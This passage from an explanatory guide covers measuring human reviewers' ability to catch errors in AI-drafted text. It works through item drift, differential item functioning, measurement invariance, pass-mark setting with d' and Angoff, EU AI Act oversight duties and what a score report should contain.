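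Bogart and colleagues dropped 17 questions as outdated, obscure or off topic, and wrote 13 new ones. About a dozen original questions remained and could in principle have served as anchors, but 13 trainees per group were too few to estimate the questions' difficulty. Trainees got two questions wrong more often after the course than before it, which was a useful warning sign. The researchers found that one relied on a faulty definition and the other had an answer marked as wrong that seemed plausible, so they removed both.

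Planted errors become outdated in a different way from such questions. An invented citation is still invented five years later, so the answer key remains correct, but the item becomes less relevant if current systems no longer make that mistake. Testers can find these items by comparing the test with a recent log of AI errors from the workplace. Difficulty estimates will not reveal them, because an irrelevant item's difficulty can stay the same.

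### Items that work differently for different groups

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. Unlike drift, which is a change in how an item performs between two dates, DIF can appear on a single day. Testers usually look for DIF between groups defined by sex, language or occupation. In tests of error detection, they should also compare people who are used to different AI versions.

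Suppose some of the firm's offices still use the old model while others have used the updated one for a year. The tester sorts reviewers by their score on the rest of the test and counts how many in each group caught an invented citation.

| Score on the other items | Used to the old model | Used to the updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Middle | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| High | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

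The Mantel–Haenszel procedure combines the three rows into one odds ratio. For each row, the tester multiplies the old-model group's successes by the other group's failures and divides by the 40 people in the row. This gives 3.2, 3.6 and 3.2, which add up to 10. The tester then does the same with the old-model group's failures and the other group's successes, which gives 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2, or 4 in total. The ratio is 10/4 = 2.5, so among people with similar overall scores, those used to the old model have 2.5 times the odds of catching the citation.

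On the ability scale, the item is ln 2.5, or about 0.9 units, harder for the group with the updated model. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues use a guideline under which ratios below 1.5 are negligible and ratios of 2 or more are large. A difference like this could also explain much of the drift in the linking example. If nearly everyone was used to the old model in the spring and to the updated one in the autumn, the same 0.9-unit difference would appear as a change over time.

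The Mantel–Haenszel procedure works best when the gap is similar at every level of ability. Logistic regression can also detect a gap that varies, such as one found only among strong reviewers. The tester predicts success on the item from the score on the other items, then adds group membership, and then the interaction between score and group. The choice of method can greatly affect how many items are flagged. When Zeinfeld and colleagues compared people with chatbots on a 40-question entrance exam, Mantel–Haenszel flagged 29 questions and logistic regression, with its own threshold for a meaningful effect, flagged 10.

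To find out how many flags were false, they repeated the analysis 50 times for each exam with random samples of people in place of the chatbots. Any question flagged in those runs must have been a false alarm. A firm could run the same check by randomly splitting reviewers from one office into groups. In the invented example, chance would produce a gap this large about 4 per cent of the time, so a tester who checked 60 items would expect two or three such gaps even if the groups did not differ.

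The portrait study by Kim and Kim suggests that changing the AI system can also alter differences between age groups. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points per year of age on portraits from ChatGPT-4o and by 0.48 points on portraits from Imagen 3. Over forty years, those declines amount to about 30 and 19 points, so replacing one set of images with the other would change the apparent effect of age. But the Imagen portraits were also easier, which left less room for scores to differ. A proper test for differential item functioning (DIF) would have to match people on ability first.

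Differential item functioning (DIF) does not by itself make an item unfair. People who still use the old model may be better at catching invented citations because they see them every week, and that is a real skill. It counts in favour of a reviewer who will keep checking that model, but it is a poor reason to prefer one reviewer over another if the firm is about to move every office to the updated version.

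When no item in a test shows DIF, the test has measurement invariance. *Position* (2025) gives the formal definition by the psychometrician William Meredith:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the observed score, ξ the attribute, y a level of that attribute and g the group. Among people with the same level of the attribute, the distribution of scores must be the same in every group. Researchers usually test this in steps, each stricter than the last, as Lau and colleagues did when they compared men and women on their critical thinking scale:

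1. *Configural invariance*: the same items belong to the same factors in both groups.
2. *Metric invariance*: the items are also equally strongly related to the factors.
3. *Scalar invariance*: people with equal levels of the attribute also have the same expected score on each item.
4. *Strict invariance*: the remaining random variation in each item is also equal.

Their scale passed all four steps. Comparing group averages requires passing the scalar step. For items marked right or wrong, metric invariance corresponds to each item having the same discrimination across groups, and scalar invariance also requires the same difficulty, so the citation item in the example fails at the scalar step.

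All of these checks compare each item with the rest of the test, so they share a weakness with anchor items. If every item were 0.9 units harder for people used to the updated model, none would stand out and the whole difference would look like lower ability. The choice of matching score also affects the results. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an analysis of a safety benchmark for AI models, which items seemed to favour one developer's models depended on the ability estimate the researchers used for matching.

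### When the errors change in kind

Linking adjusts for new errors being easier or harder to see, but it is valid only if catching them takes the same ability as catching the old ones. The anchors cannot confirm this because they contain only old kinds of error. They measure how well the autumn reviewers catch those errors, and the tester then assumes that the new items belong on the same scale.

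Some evidence suggests that newer models make different kinds of errors. *ProbeLLM* (2026) compares the failures of successive models and finds that newer ones have eliminated whole categories of error, and that their remaining failures are more concentrated in specialised fields. In power engineering, *VArsity* (2025) finds that the logical errors of recent models often resemble those of students, so catching them may depend more on skill at marking coursework than on knowing the oddities of AI. The paper advises teachers to keep up with each version's typical errors.

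The mix of error types matters because some are harder to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compares omissions, contradictions and invented content in chains of reasoning, and finds that both people and AI models have the most trouble with omissions. An omission leaves no suspicious text to spot, so readers have to work out what is missing. If an update to the AI system removed most contradictions but left the omissions, the test would increasingly measure how well people can do this.

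Suppose Amara's ability to catch invented content is 1.0 and her ability to catch omissions is −0.5, while Joel's abilities are the reverse. If four-fifths of the errors in the old test are invented content and the rest are omissions, a single score will be roughly the weighted average of the two abilities, which is 0.7 for Amara and −0.2 for Joel. If four-fifths of the errors in the new test are omissions, Amara gets −0.2 and Joel gets 0.7. Their ranking reverses even though their abilities are the same, and adding the same amount to everyone's score cannot correct this.

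To find out whether detecting old and new errors takes the same ability, a tester can give both sets of items to the same people in the same week. If the two scores correlate at 0.45 and have reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.60, the correlation corrected for measurement error is 0.45/√(0.75 × 0.60) = 0.67, so the two abilities share only about 45 per cent of their variance. The tester also needs to correlate two sets of old items. If their corrected correlation is close to 1, the lower correlation between old and new items comes from the new errors and not from differences that would appear between any two sets.

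A tester can also compare how well a model with one ability and a model with two predict new answers, as Riedl and Weidmann did for people working alone and with an AI. The model with two abilities can predict better even when the correlation is fairly high. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, responses to two kinds of item correlated at 0.785, and the model with two abilities still predicted slightly better in all five splits of the data (its average prediction error was 0.278, against 0.293 for the model with one). A tester with a similar result would still need to ask whether separate scores would change any decision about a reviewer.

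Drift in the anchors can give an earlier warning. A single anchor that drifts may be faulty, but if all the anchors with invented citations become harder while those with wrong totals do not, reviewers' abilities to detect the two types of error are changing separately. A change in what the scores correlate with is another sign. For example, if reading comprehension predicted scores on the old test and subject knowledge predicts scores on the new one, the two tests probably measure different things, even if the anchors agree well.

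If the abilities differ but the error types are still in use, it is best to report a separate score for each type, with its own anchors and link. Amara would keep a high score for invented content and a low one for omissions, whatever the mix of errors in the next version. Separate scores make the test longer and do not work for error types that have no counterpart in the old test.

When most of the current errors are of that sort, the tester should end the old scale and start a new one. Results from people who took both tests can still show roughly how the scales relate, but they can't be used to convert old scores to the new scale. If the old and new abilities have a correlation of 0.67, people one standard deviation above average on the old ability would average 0.67 standard deviations above on the new one, and 95 per cent of them would fall between about 0.8 below average and 2.1 above.

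A new scale interrupts the long-term record of reviewers' performance, making it harder for a safety team to detect a decline in human checking. The team could keep giving a short set of the old items alongside the new test. This would show whether people are getting worse at catching the old errors, but steady scores on the old items would not be evidence that people can catch the new ones.

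## Setting a pass mark and reporting results

When scores from different versions of a test are comparable, an employer still has to decide what score is good enough. It can base the pass mark on how many missed errors it can tolerate in the job, or ask experts to judge what score a barely competent reviewer should achieve.

### Working out the requirement from the job

Suppose a firm sends out 1,000 AI-drafted letters a month. Its records suggest that about 100 contain an error, and it can tolerate ten of those reaching customers, so its reviewers have to catch 90 per cent. They pass every letter they flag to a specialist, who has time for about 45 needless flags a month. That is 5 per cent of the 900 correct letters. The required sensitivity is then

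required d' = z(share of errors to catch) − z(tolerable false-alarm rate)

which gives 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. Gan and Gan work through the same case. A reviewer who catches half of the errors at the same false-alarm rate, as Ben did in the earlier example, has a d' of only 1.645.

| Errors to catch | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.33 | 1.64 | 0.84 |
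| 75% | 3.00 | 2.32 | 1.52 |
| 90% | 3.61 | 2.93 | 2.12 |
| 99% | 4.65 | 3.97 | 3.17 |

Accepting more false alarms lowers the requirement considerably, but at a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent the specialist would receive 180 needless flags a month instead of 45.

A reviewer with a high enough d' can still miss too many errors if their criterion for flagging a letter is too strict. Someone with a d' of 2.93 who flags only 1 per cent of correct letters will catch about 73 per cent of the errors. The errors in the test also have to be about as hard to see as those in the real letters, or the required d' will represent a different level of skill on the test than at work.

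The d' a reviewer needs also depends on the firm's other checks. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared d' values of independent sources of evidence add up. A reviewer with a d' of 1.645 who makes full use of an automated checker with a d' of 2.5 reaches a combined d' of √(1.645² + 2.5²), or 2.99, and catches 91 per cent of errors. If the firm expects reviewers to make up for the loss of the checker when it fails, they need a d' of 2.93. Setting the standard by average cost can leave a firm exposed to such a failure. One simulated organisation with a very good checker minimised its expected costs, but its staff caught only 21.5 per cent of errors when the checker first failed.

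### Mistakes near the pass mark

Suppose the firm tests candidates on 100 wrong letters and 100 correct ones, and passes anyone with a d' of at least 2.93. The standard error of d' at that level is about 0.27, so some people will pass or fail by chance. A reviewer who would catch 85 per cent of errors in the long run, with 5 per cent false alarms, has a true d' of 2.68 and should fail, but has about a 15 per cent chance of passing. With the same false alarm rate, a reviewer who would catch 95 per cent of errors has a true d' of 3.29 and should pass, but will fail about 12 per cent of the time.

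Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, pay particular attention to these two kinds of mistake and to how retakes complicate them. A reviewer with a 15 per cent chance of passing each attempt has a 39 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if the letters are new each time and the reviewer's skill doesn't improve.

The mix of applicants also affects what share of those who pass meet the firm's requirement. If 160 of 200 candidates are like the weaker reviewer and 40 are like the stronger one, about 24 of the weaker and 35 of the stronger will pass. Four in ten of those who pass would then fall short of the requirement, even though the test gives the right result for most candidates.

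Raising the mark reduces wrong passes but increases wrong failures. With a mark of 3.37, a reviewer who only just meets the requirement passes about 6 per cent of the time, but a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of errors fails about two-thirds of the time. A firm may accept this failure rate if a missed error could injure someone, but may not if it is short of reviewers and has a second check.

Adding items reduces both kinds of mistake, and the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the candidate's distance from the mark. A few dozen letters would usually be enough to fail Ben. Cutting the 85 per cent reviewer's chance of passing to 5 per cent takes about 300 letters of each kind, and doing the same for someone who catches 88 per cent takes about 1,700. So it makes sense to give everyone a short test and continue only with candidates whose results are still close to the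 mark. The tester should fix the stopping rule in advance, because each extra look at the results gives a candidate another chance to pass by luck.

### Asking experts about a borderline reviewer

Many professional exams use the Angoff method, in which experts estimate how a barely competent candidate would do on each item. The International Association of Forensic Nurses' *Performance standards and the standard setting process* (2021) describes how the experts agree on the purpose of the exam and on what minimally competent performance looks like, and then make their estimates. They typically go through the test two or three times and examine the consequences of the resulting pass mark. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates for each item. If three experts put a barely competent reviewer's chance of catching an invented citation at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, that item adds 0.8 to the pass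 mark.

Suppose the firm's experts expect a borderline reviewer to catch 72 of the 100 errors and leave 90 of the 100 correct letters alone. The Angoff mark is then 162 out of 200, and the two rates imply a d' of about 1.86, far below the 2.93 the firm needs. Both figures can be right, because the experts judged what one can fairly expect of a reviewer, while the firm calculated what its customers need. If the firm adopts the experts' mark and changes nothing else, about 28 errors a month could reach customers instead of ten.

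If their mistakes were independent, two borderline reviewers who each checked every letter would together catch 92 per cent of the errors, but would also flag 19 per cent of the correct letters. They would probably miss many of the same errors, and so catch fewer than 92 per cent.

The Angoff method has a particular weakness with planted errors, because experts who have seen the answer key may find the errors obvious and overestimate how many a borderline reviewer would catch. They should try the items without the key first, and see real reviewers' results before their second round of estimates. Few experts have watched many people check AI output, so they may also have only a vague idea of what a borderline reviewer can do.

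A strict pass mark can leave an employer short of staff. In a scenario from FSBPT, the American federation of physical therapy licensing boards, ten experts' ratings average 80 per cent, half of the candidates would pass, and a shortage follows. The forensic nurses' association holds that no target pass rate should influence the standard. A shortage is a good reason to redesign the checking, for instance by adding a second reviewer, but it is not evidence that less skill is enough. HumRRO's *Standard Setting for High Stakes Exams* warns that a passing score not clearly linked to a job-related criterion can undermine the whole credential. For error detection, it is better to start from what the job requires and use the experts' estimates to judge how realistic that is.

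### One total or two minimums

The firm's targets are to catch 90 per cent of errors and leave 95 per cent of correct letters alone. On a test with 100 errors and 100 correct letters, those targets add up to 185 out of 200. A reviewer who catches 86 errors and leaves 99 correct letters alone scores 185, and so does one who catches 97 errors and leaves 88 correct letters alone. If the pass mark is a single total, both pass, even though the first misses too many errors and the second sends the specialist 12 needless flags, more than twice the 5 that the target allows.

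A rule with separate minimums for errors caught and correct output left alone would fail both. Peh and colleagues use such a rule within their checking tasks and also require candidates to pass every area of the test. They cite data from one medical school, where many candidates with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety.

But both reviewers have a d' above 3, so they can tell wrong letters from correct ones well enough for the job. They may only need instructions on when to flag a letter, followed by a retest. Someone who misses a minimum and also has a low d' needs training or different work. The firm should use the minimums to decide who may start work, and d' to decide what to do about those who fail.

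Each extra minimum also makes a good candidate more likely to fail by chance. Someone with an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each minimum has a 90 per cent chance of meeting two out of two, but only a 74 per cent chance of meeting six out of six. When Peh and colleagues graded simulated candidates, a single careless fault was enough to fail the whole test if each area had one item, but not if each had two shorter items.

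### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act regulates human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or built into products like medical devices. These rules usually don't cover ordinary checking of AI-drafted letters.

Article 14 concerns the system's design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets overseers understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on AI output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

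The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that organisations using the systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. Neither article prescribes a test of error detection, a detection rate or a pass mark. The Act provides for Commission guidelines on both articles, which could add detail. A test result could help to show competence, but not that a reviewer has the authority to stop the system or enough time to check its output.

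These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A more general duty concerning staff's AI literacy has applied since February 2025, but the 2026 regulation now requires organisations only to take measures to support that literacy, not to ensure it.

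### What a score report should contain

A reader of a test result needs to know what the test-taker checked and under what conditions. The invented report below gives Amara's result on a test of contract summaries.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI version | Stored drafts from the firm's drafting model, version 4.1, produced in November 2026 |
| Task | Checking one-page summaries of supply contracts against the contracts |
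| Error types | 40 unsupported claims, 30 wrong figures or dates, 30 omitted conditions, all planted |
| Error rate | 100 of 200 summaries contained one error; about 10% do at work |
| Conditions | Supervised room, no AI help, five two-hour sittings on three days |
| Errors caught | 92% (95% interval 85 to 96) |
| Correct summaries flagged | 4% (95% interval 2 to 10) |
| Sensitivity and criterion | d' 3.08 (95% interval 2.5 to 3.6); c 0.16 |
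| Pass mark | d' of 2.93, from catching 90% of errors with 5% false alarms |
| By error type | Caught 39 of 40 unsupported claims, 29 of 30 wrong figures or dates, 24 of 30 omissions |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or the next change of model if sooner |

Amara passed, but the interval for her d' extends well below the mark, so a more cautious firm would test her on more summaries before approving her. She caught only 80 per cent of the 30 omissions, and the interval for that figure runs from about 63 to 90 per cent, which is reason enough to test her further before relying on her to find omissions. Managers may also want the result as counts. If her rates hold at work, then among 1,000 summaries of which 100 contain an error, she would miss about eight errors and needlessly flag about 36 correct summaries. Her rates may differ at work, because half of the test summaries contained errors, and people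 who meet errors less often may flag less readily.

Nobody knows how long a result like this stays valid, so any expiry date is partly a guess. Other professions set fixed intervals. Gan and Gan report that American nuclear reactor operators take an operating test every year and must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep active status. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for checking AI, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests and a supervised return for reviewers who fall below the minimum.

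A certificate that read "Amara can oversee AI" would leave out these details and imply far more than her test showed. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include several other activities in oversight, such as taking over when a system fails, stepping in to prevent harm and watching for unfairness across many decisions. They add that error detection depends on the overseer's capability, how detectable the errors are and whether the available interventions work. Amara's ten hours with contract summaries tested only how well she detected three kinds of error from one model.

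### Matching the evidence to the use

A researcher comparing two interfaces needs an accurate estimate of the difference between group averages, but doesn't need a pass mark. Individual scores can be quite imprecise, as long as there are enough people, the researcher assigns them to the interfaces at random, and both groups judge equivalent items. About 64 people per group give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. To claim that an interface will help with other tasks or models, the researcher would have to test those too.

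For training feedback, the detail matters more than the total. Telling Amara that she missed six omissions, and showing her each one, is more useful than telling her that her d' is 3.08. If the diagnosis is wrong, she loses perhaps an afternoon to unnecessary practice, so a tester can act on weaker evidence. The tester mainly needs to establish that practice on the error types a person missed leads them to catch more of those errors in new material. Items used for teaching should not appear in later tests.

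Certifying individuals requires far more, because a wrong decision can deprive someone of a job or leave an unsafe reviewer in place. The tester needs precise scores near the pass mark, evidence that the scores predict how well people catch errors at work, checks that items are fair to different groups, and safeguards against test-takers copying from an AI. The tester also needs to document why the pass mark was chosen. Margolis and colleagues advise starting from a clear statement of the credential's purpose, which for licensing and certification is to protect the public by ensuring minimum competence. They also note the criticism that such exams can keep out qualified people, particularly those from underserved communities.

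Peh and colleagues list what their test still lacks for this purpose. Their design team set the pass mark without a panel of experts and checked it against simulated copiers. They still need to compare test results with real work, compare human markers with the automated one, and check for items that disadvantage particular groups.
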